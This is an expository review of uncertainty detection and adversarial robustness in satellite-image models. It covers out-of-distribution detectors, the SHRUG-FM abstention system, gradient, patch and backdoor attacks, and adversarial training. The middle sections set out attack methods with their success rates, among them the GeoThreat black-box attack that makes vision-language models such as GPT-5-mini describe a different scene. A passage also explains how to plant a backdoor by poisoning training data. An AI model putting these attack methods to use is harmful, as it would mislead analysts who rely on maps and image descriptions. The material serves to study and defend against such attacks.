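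Their software rescales each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies it by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant variables don't affect the distances. For each new pixel k, it finds the distance d to the nearest training point and divides it by the average distance between training points:

$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d}$$

If the nearest training point is 2.46 away and training points are 2.29 apart on average, this dissimilarity index is 1.07. The software computes the same index for each training point, using only neighbours from other cross-validation folds, and sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those values.

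Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile by testing several cut-offs on 972 simulated maps of Europe whose true values they knew. The actual error inside the resulting area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. Errors were considerably higher outside the area.

A random forest's own error ranges don't show this problem. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree predicts a constant value, so the spread of their predictions stops growing no matter how far a new pixel is from that data.

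If the cross-validation folds are separate regions, neighbours in other folds are usually farther away. This raises the cut-off, which enlarges the area and increases the expected error inside it. A later version of the method uses a different cut-off, which *waywiser* (2023) gives as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points close to each new pixel. Without this count, a single odd training point could bring a whole mountain range inside the area.

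No such distance can detect a change in what the inputs mean, as when the same radar brightness indicates water on European farmland but bare mud in a delta.

### Distances inside a neural network

Raw pixels are poor material for distances, because moving a field boundary by one pixel changes many values but hardly changes the scene. Detectors for neural networks therefore usually compare features. The Mahalanobis distance from an image's features z to the average features μ of a class is

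$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where Σ describes how features normally vary and covary. With a single feature, a difference of 6 counts as 3 if the standard deviation is 2. The detector flags images that are far from every class.

Detecting unfamiliar images by their features works only if those features are unusual. If cloud barely changes the features, as may have happened with the satellite-pretrained encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested, the detector will miss the cloud, just as the probe's confidence failed to reflect it.

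TARDIS, the detector that Ekim and colleagues developed, learns the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar from unlabelled images. It needs a trained model, some of the model's training images, and a sample of images from wherever the model will be used. It works in four steps:

1. Pass both sets of images through the model and record the activations of one internal layer.
2. Group the combined activations into clusters.
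3. Label a new image "familiar" if training images make up at least a set share of its cluster, such as 10%, and "unfamiliar" otherwise.
4. Train a simple classifier (logistic regression) on these surrogate labels and use it to judge later images.

The last step matters because clusters alone were much less accurate. Ekim and colleagues ran 17 tests and measured how often TARDIS ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing). It scored 1.00 when a building-mapping model moved from floods in Nepal to floods in the American Midwest, and 0.89 between western and eastern Europe. When they removed one land-cover class from the training data, TARDIS scored 1.00 if that class was sea and lakes but 0.56 if it was highways. The highway result may be near random because a highway is a thin line across a scene that otherwise looks like farmland or suburbs.

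TARDIS averaged 0.95 on removed classes, compared with 0.90 for plain softmax confidence and 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance. However, the ten individual scores that Ekim and colleagues list average only 0.88, so the lead over softmax confidence is doubtful. In these tests, every image in the sample from the new setting was unfamiliar, whereas a real sample would also include familiar ones.

Ekim and colleagues then applied TARDIS to a model that maps farm fields, using 1,200 random Sentinel-2 locations around the world. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts and icy regions, which are unlike the model's training data. But the model can still be right in unfamiliar places, as when it finds no fields in the Sahara, so an unfamiliarity score has to be checked against actual errors before anyone uses it to withhold answers.

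*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that detecting unfamiliar inputs has received relatively little attention in remote sensing. Newer work includes a detector that Wang, Ji and colleagues present in *RS-OOD* (2025). It combines images with text and needs only a few labelled examples.

### Predicting the loss on a new image

Another approach is to predict the error itself. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025) froze an encoder and trained a small network on its features to rank images by the loss they caused in pretraining. The network can then score images from a new task without labels for that task.

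They tested this on datasets that included trees in Chile and New Zealand and floating debris at sea. Networks trained on European land images gave useful scores on all of these. Networks trained on everyday photographs did worse than random guessing. Their encoders produced similarly good features, so the fault lay in the small uncertainty network. Scores were most reliable when the new images had about the same pixel size as the pretraining images.

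Kondylatos and colleagues also discarded the images with the highest uncertainty scores from each dataset and measured the loss of a separate, task-specific model on the rest. The loss generally fell, except on a dataset of French aerial photographs, where the scores matched the worst pixel in each image but not the average pixel. An image in that dataset could therefore be discarded because of one small uncertain area.

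The scores were higher for images that the creators of one dataset had rejected because of cloud, shadow or snow. This is encouraging for quality control, but the experiments used only the red, green and blue bands. Simple scenes also tended to get low scores and cluttered scenes high ones. A wide, smooth stretch of floodwater might therefore get a low score and be treated as familiar, even if the model's training data contained nothing like it.

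### Noticing lost calibration on board a satellite

A satellite that processes its own images needs to detect when its sensor becomes noisy without waiting for labelled data. *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2024) proposes monitoring the average size of the conformal label sets, which takes little computation. Noise breaks the coverage guarantee, but it may also make the sets larger, so their growth could reveal the noise without labels.

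Researchers added simulated sensor noise to Sentinel-2 images with ten land-cover classes. At a 5% error rate, ResNet50's average prediction set grew from 1.2 labels on clean images to 7.7 under the strongest Gaussian noise, which would be an obvious warning. The sets from InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 stayed close to one label throughout because these networks remained confident under noise. Temperature scaling hardly changed how any network's uncertainty responded to the noise.

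Bhattacharjee and Jung therefore recommend choosing a network whose uncertainty rises under noise. Before launch, a team would need to confirm that it does so on realistically degraded images, because a monitor based on an overconfident model would fail to flag them.

### How SHRUG-FM accepts or declines a scene

*SHRUG-FM* combines several of these ideas in a system that decides whether to use each map from a geospatial foundation model. Its developers used an encoder pretrained on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images from 250,000 locations. The system processes each scene in four steps.

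1. **The place.** The system looks up geophysical features of the location, such as elevation, slope, snow and forest cover, and computes each one's percentile among the pretraining locations. A slope at the 99th percentile is unusually steep. It also estimates how densely the pretraining locations cover the surrounding region.

2. **The embedding.** The developers grouped the features (embeddings) of the pretraining images into 64 clusters, so that users need only the cluster centres and not the full archive. The system divides the scene's distance to its nearest centre by the average distance within that cluster. It also computes a score that compares the nearest centre with all the others:

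$$\mathrm{NCDD} = \sum_{j \ne c} d_j - (k-1)\,d_c$$

Here d is the scaled distance to a centre, c is the nearest cluster and k is the number of clusters. With three clusters at distances of 1, 5 and 6, the score is 11 − 2 = 9. With distances of 4, 5 and 5, it is 10 − 8 = 2, and this low score suggests that the scene belongs to no cluster.

3. **The ensemble.** Several networks map the fire, flood or landslide. The system computes their average entropy and their mutual information, which measures disagreement, and averages each over the pixels that the ensemble considers possibly affected. For floods, a probability of 0.05 is enough for a pixel to count. A flood that every network confidently misses may still leave no pixels to average.

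4. **The decision.** A decision tree asks at most three yes-or-no questions about these numbers and then accepts or declines the map. In an example for burn scars, the tree declines a scene with a low NCDD. It accepts the others unless the networks disagree strongly.

The developers trained the tree on scenes with known answers. They counted a map as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. The table gives the failure rate among accepted maps when the system keeps 100%, 75% or 50% of all maps, and the rate when it uses only ensemble disagreement to choose which to keep.

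| Task | All maps | 75% kept, SHRUG-FM | 75% kept, disagreement alone | 50% kept, SHRUG-FM | 50% kept, disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 0.33 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.090 | 0.137 |
| Floods | 0.21 | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Landslides | 0.53 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.425 | 0.412 |

Declining half of the maps greatly reduced the failure rate for burn scars and roughly halved it for floods, but more than two in five accepted landslide maps were still failures. At 50% retention, the combined system clearly beat disagreement alone only for burn scars, though averaged over all retention levels it beat each individual signal on all three tasks. The landslide test had only 68 images, so at 50% retention one additional failure raises the rate by about three percentage points.

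Leaving out the geophysical features improved the average over retention levels on all three tasks, and a tree that used only the two ensemble measures beat the full system on burn scars and floods. The developers kept the geophysical features to help people understand why the system declined a scene. But the final trees hardly ever used any of them except the density of pretraining locations, so the others could explain very few decisions. The embedding distances seemed to help with landslides, though results varied widely between training runs.

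The success of ensemble disagreement here is compatible with the failure of confidence-based abstention under heavy cloud, because the flood patches had little cloud and the ensembles consisted of full mapping networks rather than small probes. A team that expects cloudy images would have to test SHRUG-FM on them separately.

### When the declined scenes are the disasters

A system can lower its failure rate by declining the scenes that matter most, which can make it useless. Suppose a model maps 100 scenes, 90 ordinary and ten severely flooded, and fails on five of the ordinary scenes and six of the flooded ones, a failure rate of 11%. If the system declines all ten flooded scenes, the rate falls to 5.6%, but the accepted maps no longer include any of the places that need boats.

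A detector could easily decline scenes of extreme floods, because such floods are rare in training data and therefore look unfamiliar. A detector based on the density of pretraining locations would also decline more scenes from regions with few such locations. Anyone judging such a system should ask for the share of scenes it retains, separately by event severity and by region. The map must also mark declined scenes as "not assessed", since a blank area can look dry.

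Someone then has to review the patches the system declined. At 50% retention on the flood test, SHRUG-FM would decline 968 patches, each roughly 2.5 km on a side. Based on the published rates, about 300 of the maps for those patches would be failures and 660 would be acceptable, while about 100 failures would remain among the maps the system kept. If an analyst spent five minutes on each declined patch, the review would take about 80 hours, mostly in the days after a disaster.

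The SHRUG-FM paper proposes sending declined maps to human analysts or more accurate models, showing reviewers which signals led to each decision, and regularly updating the system with newly labelled scenes. It does not measure how quickly or accurately reviewers would work. An agency would need to arrange review capacity before a flood and prioritise populated areas, even where the model is only slightly unsure.

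When a model declines to judge a scene, the reason should also determine what happens next. If the image is clear but shows a river delta unfamiliar to the model, an analyst can often map it, and the resulting labels can improve the model. If thick cloud hides the ground, the analyst can't see it either, so the information should come from a radar satellite or someone at the site.

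## Adversarial attacks on optical, hyperspectral and radar images

An attacker's access determines what they can change. Someone on the ground can alter the scene before the satellite passes over, for example by placing a printed pattern beside an aircraft. Someone who handles the image file can edit its pixels before it reaches the user. Someone who contributes training data can supply wrong labels or doctored images.

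Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, distinguish physical attacks, made before the image is captured, from digital attacks, which change the recorded pixels. They also classify attackers by their knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and parameters, a grey-box attacker has part of this information, and a black-box attacker has none of it and must work from a substitute model or from the model's outputs for test images. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a specific one, such as "forest" for a clearing.

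Attackers may know much of a system built on a public geospatial foundation model. Most of the papers that Corley and colleagues audited released the model's weights. If a team adds a private probe to one of these encoders, an attacker can download everything except the probe.

### Would anyone attack a satellite map?

The usual objection is that an attacker rarely has access to a satellite's processing chain. To alter a Sentinel-2 image at its source, they would have to break into ESA's systems, and someone who could do that could probably break into the mapping agency and change the finished map instead. Sentinel-2 would also photograph the real scene again five days later.

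This objection is strong for images that come straight from a space agency, but many users get theirs from mirrors, cloud platforms or resellers, and an attacker needs to control only one of those copies. Comparing a file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with the agency's would reveal an edit, but a mosaic that a reseller has assembled has no original to compare it with. Sometimes the person under scrutiny supplies the images, as when a farmer sends drone photographs with an insurance claim. An attacker who places a pattern on the ground needs no access to any computer. Training labels may also come from many sources, as in the ForTy forest dataset.

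Some people also have a motive to attack these models. A landowner who clears forest illegally, for example, would benefit from a map that still shows trees, but often has easier options than an adversarial example, such as clearing in the cloudy season. A sophisticated attack makes more sense where one altered file could affect many decisions.

Attacks are also useful as a test when no attacker exists. Chen and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025), assume an attacker with full knowledge of the network to measure the worst case. If no change within a perturbation budget can alter a label, no sensor noise or compression error within that budget can alter it. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded.

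The results below come from experiments, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the image and the map both look normal after a successful attack.

### Following the gradient

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss L on its training images. An attack uses the same calculation but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase L. The gradient ∇L shows how L changes with a small increase in each pixel value.

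The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. For an image x with the correct label y and a budget ε,

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The sign is +1 where a higher pixel value would increase the loss and −1 where a lower one would. With ε = 0.03 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a red value of 0.40 becomes either 0.43 or 0.37. Every value changes by the full budget, including those with little effect on the loss. This budget limits the change to each value separately (the L∞ norm). Other attacks limit the combined size of all the changes (the L2 norm), which allows large changes to a few pixels.

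FGSM assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the step. In a deep network it usually doesn't, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip function resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, the red value can rise from 0.40 to 0.43 in three steps and then stay there, or fall again if the gradient changes sign. PGD usually starts from a randomly perturbed copy of the image, so repeated attempts can explore different directions. Some versions add momentum, which carries over part of the previous gradients and smooths the path.

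Other attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label. One of them, DeepFool, gives a measure of robustness that needs no fixed budget:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lVert r_i \rVert_2}{\lVert x_i \rVert_2}$$

Here r is the smallest change the attack finds for image x. A ρ of 0.02 means that a change of about 2% of the image's overall magnitude was typically enough.

Accuracy under attack means little unless the type of attack and its budget are stated. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of efficient radar classifiers, follows common practice and defines adversarial robustness as accuracy against PGD at a stated budget. Figures from papers that use different budgets are not comparable.

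### How many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the number of bands can matter. It multiplies each band's value by a weight w and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every band by ε in the most harmful direction, the score moves by

$$\Delta = \epsilon \sum_{b=1}^{B} |w_b|$$

If no single value changes by more than ε = 0.01 and the mean absolute weight is 0.1, the score moves by 0.003 over three bands and by 0.2 over 200. A pixel whose score is 0.1 above the boundary between "forest" and "cleared" would keep its label in the three-band image but lose it in the 200-band one.

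Random noise of the same size does less harm because its effects partly cancel across bands. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each band moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the standard deviation of the change in score is about 0.0017 with three bands and 0.014 with 200. The attack therefore changes the score about 14 times as much as typical noise with 200 bands, but less than twice as much with three. So a model can do well in tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

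Having more spectral bands does not necessarily make a hyperspectral model more vulnerable. If training spreads the same total weight over more bands, the mean weight per band falls and an attack moves the score no further than before. Attackers can also combine small changes across neighbouring pixels, and even a three-band colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives them 150,528 input values to change.

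### Attacks that work on more than one image or model

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that misleads the model on most images, whereas PGD computes a new change for each image. An attacker finds the pattern by combining gradients from many images, and could then add it to every file without further calculation. Mei and colleagues cite work showing that such patterns exist and can also mislead other networks.

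In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes an altered image with it, and uses that image against the real model. This works when both models respond to similar features. It often fails when the alteration fits the substitute too closely, so attackers randomly transform the image during the computation or combine the gradients of several substitutes.

A patch attack confines the change to one area but allows any pixel values there:

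$$x^{*} = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot p$$

M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. A patch is usually visible, but it can be printed, whereas a faint change spread over the whole image is lost when the image is printed and photographed.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through its training data. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures of clearings to a public dataset, each with the same small mark and the label "forest". A network trained on this dataset learns to associate the mark with forest. It labels unmarked clearings correctly, so its accuracy and calibration on ordinary test images look normal, but it maps marked clearings as forest. Mislabelling clearings without adding a mark is simpler, but the model then makes errors on ordinary clearings too, which independent test labels would reveal.

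Mei and colleagues also list attacks that alter the stored parameters of a trained model. Downloading an encoder from an unofficial mirror therefore carries a similar risk to downloading images from one.

### Optical images: the 2023 benchmark

Mei and colleagues tested 23 image classifiers on AID, a set of 10,000 aerial images from Google Earth in 30 scene categories. They used half the images for training and half for testing. They used one network to create each adversarial image and then tested it on all the networks, so the results include both white-box and transfer attacks.

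In white-box attacks, AutoAttack, which combines several methods, reduced the accuracy of even the most robust classifier to below 0.05%. FGSM was weaker. Most classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy with a small perturbation budget, but most fell below 30% with larger budgets.

The attacks were much less reliable against networks other than the one they were built on. FGSM with a small perturbation budget had almost no effect on these networks, and the iterative method with momentum was the most effective. Attacks built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, worked well against ResNets of other sizes, but attacks transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers.

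Mei and colleagues conclude that transformers are the more resilient type, particularly in black-box tests. But in their white-box results, none of the five classifiers most robust to PGD is a transformer. The advantage may therefore come largely from the attacker using a different type of network as the substitute, in which case it would shrink if the substitute were also a transformer.

Mei and colleagues trained 20 object detectors on DOTA, a set of 2,806 aerial images, and tested patches both digitally and in print. The printed tests used 18 aircraft in a scene at 1:400 scale. They counted an aircraft as missed if the detector's confidence was below 0.2. The most effective patterns lay in the background around the aircraft. In white-box tests, these made ten of the detectors miss every aircraft. A pattern computed on one small detector also hid all the aircraft from seven others.

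These tests show that a pattern can still work after being printed and photographed, and that detectors depend heavily on what surrounds an object. They don't show that it would work from orbit, through haze and at varying sun angles. An aircraft 40 m long is 10 cm long at 1:400 scale, so a full-size pattern would have to be 400 times as long and as wide. The aircraft would also be only four pixels long in a 10 m Sentinel-2 image, and any detail finer than a pixel would average out. Printed patterns are therefore mainly a threat to models that detect individual objects in sharp images. An attacker targeting a forest map with 10 m pixels would have to change the appearance of whole plots of land.

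Digital attacks are less restricted and can also be selective. Bai and colleagues (cited in the GeoThreat study below) altered images so that a segmentation model misclassified only chosen classes. Such an attack could remove clearings from a map but leave rivers and roads correct, so someone who checked the map quickly would see nothing wrong.

### Making a vision-language model describe a different place

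Analysts can now question vision-language models about satellite images and get written answers. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked such models without access to their parameters. They tried to make the models give a specific wrong description, for example of a car park when the image shows houses.

The attack needs a target image of the scene that the model should describe. It changes the original image x until an encoder f produces features similar to those of the target x_t:

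$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\big)$$

The substitute encoders were five versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Fu and colleagues compared features of the whole image and of its most relevant parts. They ran the attack for 300 steps and let each pixel value change by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range.

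They tested the attack on 500 pairs of images from two collections of scenes, using each collection in turn as the source of the targets. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how closely the description of the altered image matched that of the target, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates, averaged over both choices of target collection, for GeoThreat and for SSA-CWA, one of the strongest earlier methods.

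| Model attacked | Type | SSA-CWA | GeoThreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | general, open | 68.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | general, open | 51.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | general, open | 67.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | general, commercial | 34.5% | 60.3% |
| GeoChat | satellite and aerial | 50.2% | 73.5% |
| TeoChat | satellite and aerial | 60.1% | 71.7% |

No description of an unaltered image passed the threshold. Attacks succeeded much more often when they used several substitute encoders. In one direction, an older method succeeded against InstructBLIP 22% of the time with its best single encoder and 42% with all five.

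Compared with the 2023 benchmark, these results greatly weaken the argument that keeping a model secret makes it safe. But the attackers had an advantage with LLaVA-1.5, which itself uses a CLIP encoder, so the substitute models were similar to part of it. This may help explain why the attack worked less often on GPT-5-mini, whose design is not public. The attackers also had a rather large budget. Against GPT-5-mini, the average rating was 0.50 in one direction and 0.61 in the other, and a rating just above 0.5 may mean that the description only partly matched the target.

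Fu and colleagues also tried to change the scene category that the models chose from a list. They report that TeoChat and GeoChat, the two models specialised in satellite and aerial images, were more vulnerable than the general ones. For descriptions, however, all three open general models were at least as easy to mislead as the specialised ones. The evidence that specialisation makes a model more vulnerable is therefore mixed.

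All these images had only red, green and blue bands and measured 224 by 224 pixels. A system that uses Sentinel-2's infrared bands would need a separate test, because CLIP cannot directly substitute for a model with 13 bands.

### Hyperspectral images and believable spectra

Real materials have fairly smooth spectra, so neighbouring bands usually have similar values. FGSM may raise one band by 0.01 and lower the next by 0.01, which gives the spectrum a zigzag that no mineral or leaf would produce. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep the altered spectrum realistic.

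One way to do this is to change groups of neighbouring bands by the same amount, which in theory weakens the attack. Suppose a linear classifier has 200 bands in ten groups of 20, and each group has 12 weights of +0.1 and eight of −0.1. Changing each band independently by up to 0.01 can move the score by 0.2. If all the bands in a group must move together, most of the effect cancels and the score moves by at most 0.04. Another way is to treat each pixel as a mixture of materials and alter their proportions, so that the result is still a possible mixture. Fu and colleagues cite an attack guided by this kind of unmixing.

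Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*, studied how attacks transfer between five networks on three standard images taken from aircraft. The networks classify each pixel from the 32 by 32 pixel window around it. The new attack divides this window into 27 blocks, three along each side and three across the bands, and randomly transforms each block. It averages the gradients over ten copies transformed this way, and also pushes the network's internal features away from those of the original image.

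The table gives the average accuracy of four networks on altered images computed with a fifth, VGG-11. The paper describes the budget as an L1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes, but its algorithm limits the change to each value.

| Image | Bands | Unaltered | FGSM, budget 0.03 | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 20 urban classes | 48 | 98.6% | 67.1% | 66.0% | 24.8% |
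| Pavia, 9 urban classes | 103 | 99.9% | 51.0% | 60.5% | 22.7% |
| Indian Pines, 16 mostly crop classes | 200 | 99.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 75.1% |

Indian Pines, the image with the most bands, was the hardest to attack, although the linear example might suggest the opposite. At a budget of 0.01, no attack on it transferred from one network to another. Liu and colleagues think this is because the crops have similar spectra and each network relies on different narrow groups of bands, so a change that harms one network does not affect the bands another uses.

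That can't be the whole explanation, because white-box attacks on Indian Pines were weak too. FGSM with a budget of 0.01 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy only to 91.2%, compared with 29.7% on Houston. The scaling of pixel values before training could also matter, since a change of 0.01 is relatively larger when most values lie close together.

Smooth changes also transferred to other networks. Liu and colleagues included an older attack that applies the same change within small groups of pixels and bands. On Houston and Pavia, at a budget of 0.03, adding this constraint to an iterative attack lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 13 points in all 16 black-box comparisons. Smooth changes may transfer better because they fit the substitute network less closely. A system that only checks for zigzags in the spectrum would miss them.

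Smoothing the spectra by averaging each value over seven bands did not undo the new attack either. It raised the mean accuracy on Pavia from 22.7% to 30.5%. The size of the change to the pixel values does not reveal the attack. If those values were reflectances, a change of 0.01 would be one percentage point, which equals the standard error that Coleman and colleagues found when they compared EMIT with ground measurements.

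The experiments probably make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. They compute a separate change for each window, but the windows of neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely. An attacker who edits a real file can give each pixel only one set of values, which has to work in up to 1,024 windows. The accuracies above 99% also come from test pixels in the same image as the training pixels. None of the three images comes from a satellite, and the experiments did not test physical changes on the ground.

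### Radar images: why faint pixel noise needs access to the file

In a SAR image, even a tiny reflector appears as a spot of a fixed shape that can extend over several pixels, so nobody on the ground can brighten one pixel by 3% and darken the next by 3%, as FGSM might require. Speckle also makes such small changes unpredictable. In an image without averaging, the standard deviation of the brightness over a uniform field is as large as the mean, and the speckle pattern changes with the viewing angle. These limits apply only to physical attacks, because someone who edits the file can write any value into any pixel.

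A scattering-based attack assumes instead that the attacker adds a few reflectors to the scene. A physical model then predicts their effect on the image. In simplified form, the brightness at position r becomes

$$I'(r) = \Big|\,E(r) + \sum_k A_k\, h(r - r_k)\Big|^2$$

E is the signal from the original scene, A describes the strength and phase (the timing of the wave) of an added echo, r_k is the reflector's position, and h is the shape of the spot it makes. The attack searches over a few positions and strengths instead of changing thousands of pixel values separately.

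A physical attack on radar is hard to make both reliable and inconspicuous, because the effect of a weak reflector depends on the phase of its echo. If the original signal and the added echo both have an amplitude of 1, the brightness (the square of the combined amplitude) is 4 when they reinforce each other and 0 when they cancel. At a wavelength of about 5 cm, moving the reflector little more than a centimetre towards the radar switches between the two. An echo with an amplitude of 10 gives a brightness between 81 and 121, which is predictable but stands out as a bright spot.

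Fu and colleagues cite a scattering-guided attack on SAR target recognition, and *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks that are meant to work from any viewing angle. Simulations are more physically realistic than pixel noise, but they assume that the reflectors and the ground behave as modelled. Testing the attacks by flying a radar over real objects would provide stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues studied digital attacks on radar image classifiers, using MSTAR, which contains images of military vehicles, and OpenSARShip, which contains images of ships. They trained five convolutional networks, which had between 0.39 and 42.5 million parameters on one of the two datasets, and attacked them with six white-box methods, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. They compared ordinary networks with versions given adversarial training, which a later section covers.

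Chen and colleagues found significant differences in robustness between the networks. These differences would hardly show in accuracy on unaltered images, because published accuracy on MSTAR rose from 84.66% in 2014 to over 99% in 2016 and has stayed there. They also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's score back to the pixels that contributed to it, to see how an attack changes which pixels a label is based on. They consider this promising but note limits to how far the networks can be interpreted.

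Chen and colleagues argue that radar images can be misleading even when nobody has altered them, and call such images innate adversarial examples. A bridge over water, for example, may appear as several parallel bright lines, because some echoes return directly from the bridge, some bounce off the water, and others take longer paths between the two. Because nobody made these images misleading on purpose, they are better treated as ordinary hard cases, which a team can collect and add to its training data.

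### Military targets and environmental maps

Most of this radar research concerns military target recognition. *ARMOR* mentions defence missions as a reason to study robustness, and *MAS-PD* tests transfer attacks on the MSTAR vehicles. Its attacks, built on transformers, succeeded on average 68.82% of the time against other transformers and 67.14% against convolutional networks. The four older methods it tested averaged at most 50% and less than 40%, respectively. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps radar images. It argues that these images contain so little information about the target that networks rely too much on the background. Mei and colleagues found something similar for aircraft in optical images.

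In target recognition, each image typically shows one vehicle or ship that fills a small part of the frame, and an adversary has both the motive and the means to hide it. A few well-placed bright spots may be enough to change the label. A flood map covers thousands of hectares and has no single target. With 10 m pixels, physically hiding one flooded hectare would require changing the echo from 100 pixels, and a reflector that brightens a few of them would leave most of the water visible. Success rates on MSTAR are therefore very weak evidence about physical attacks on flood maps.

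They are more relevant to edited files, because gradient attacks work the same way on a flood model as on a vehicle classifier. But a team testing its flood model this way has to choose the budget carefully. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with water at 0.05 and land at 0.50. A fixed budget of 0.03 allows a 60% change in the water but only a 6% change in the land, so the test would mostly measure how easily an attacker can brighten water. Since speckle multiplies the brightness, a budget in per cent or in decibels (a logarithmic scale common in radar analysis) allows the same relative change in both surfaces.

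## Training, cleaning and certifying models against attack

A white-box attack can ruin the output of an undefended model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) attacked six models that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. Their average scores ranged from 61.5 to 76.0 out of 100 on clean images and from 8.0 to 11.3 under attack. Developers can reduce such losses by training the model on altered images, cleaning each image before the model processes it, or choosing a network design that is less vulnerable to attack. They can also prove that very small changes to an image will not alter its label.

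### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training searches for parameters that give a low loss even after each image has changed in the most harmful way the perturbation budget ε allows:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

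Here f is the network and δ is the change to the image x. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so the software approximates it. For each batch of images, it keeps the parameters fixed and takes a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a δ that raises the loss. It then keeps the altered images fixed and updates the parameters to lower the loss on them. The next batch needs a new attack because the updated network has different weaknesses.

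Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with five PGD steps per update takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten takes about 11 times as much.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images. Suppose forest and cleared land differ by 0.04 in one band, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with the common budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse the difference by raising the lower value and reducing the higher one. Training on such images teaches the network to ignore the band, even though it is informative on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a substantial loss of clean accuracy on everyday photographs, even compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust ImageNet models it covers correctly label 50 to 84% of clean images, and 26 to 64% under AutoAttack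 with a budget of 4/255.

### What attacks remove from a hyperspectral image

Small differences between bands matter most in hyperspectral images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on four standard images: Pavia University, Houston, Washington DC and Salinas Valley. They trained against five-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, then tested at the same budget against PGD with up to 50 steps, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack and AutoAttack.

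They found that the altered training images had lost much of the spectral information that separates the classes. The attack weakened and shifted the near-infrared rise typical of meadows. It also suppressed the visible part of the bare-soil spectrum, so that soil looked more like vegetation, and added zigzags between neighbouring bands. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss with the spectral angle between the average spectra μ of two classes:

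$$\theta_{kl} = \arccos\frac{\mu_k \cdot \mu_l}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert\,\lVert\mu_l\rVert}$$

The angle measures how much spectra differ in shape, regardless of overall brightness. On the Pavia image, the attack reduced the average angle between a class and the others from 65.0° to 49.9° for meadows and from 70.7° to 54.2° for bare soil.

After ordinary adversarial training, the errors were concentrated in one class per image, meadows in Pavia and untrained grapes in Salinas. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the damaged spectra because errors were spread more evenly on two optical datasets. Class size may also contribute, since meadows and untrained grapes are the largest classes in their images, whereas EuroSAT, one of the optical datasets, has classes of similar size.

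AT-HARL and AT-RA are two alternative remedies. AT-HARL adds two terms to the loss. One divides each class's loss by the class's average spectral angle, which gives more weight to classes that resemble others. The other is meant to give rare classes more weight. AT-RA applies random changes such as rotation, shifting and brightening to the training images before attacking them. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a general-purpose network, with ordinary adversarial training (AT) and AT-HARL.

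| Image | Clean, AT | Clean, AT-HARL | 50-step PGD, AT | 50-step PGD, AT-HARL | AutoAttack, AT | AutoAttack, AT-HARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1% | 97.9% | 75.3% | 81.9% | 72.9% | 76.9% |
| Houston | 92.5% | 94.9% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 27.5% | 31.6% |
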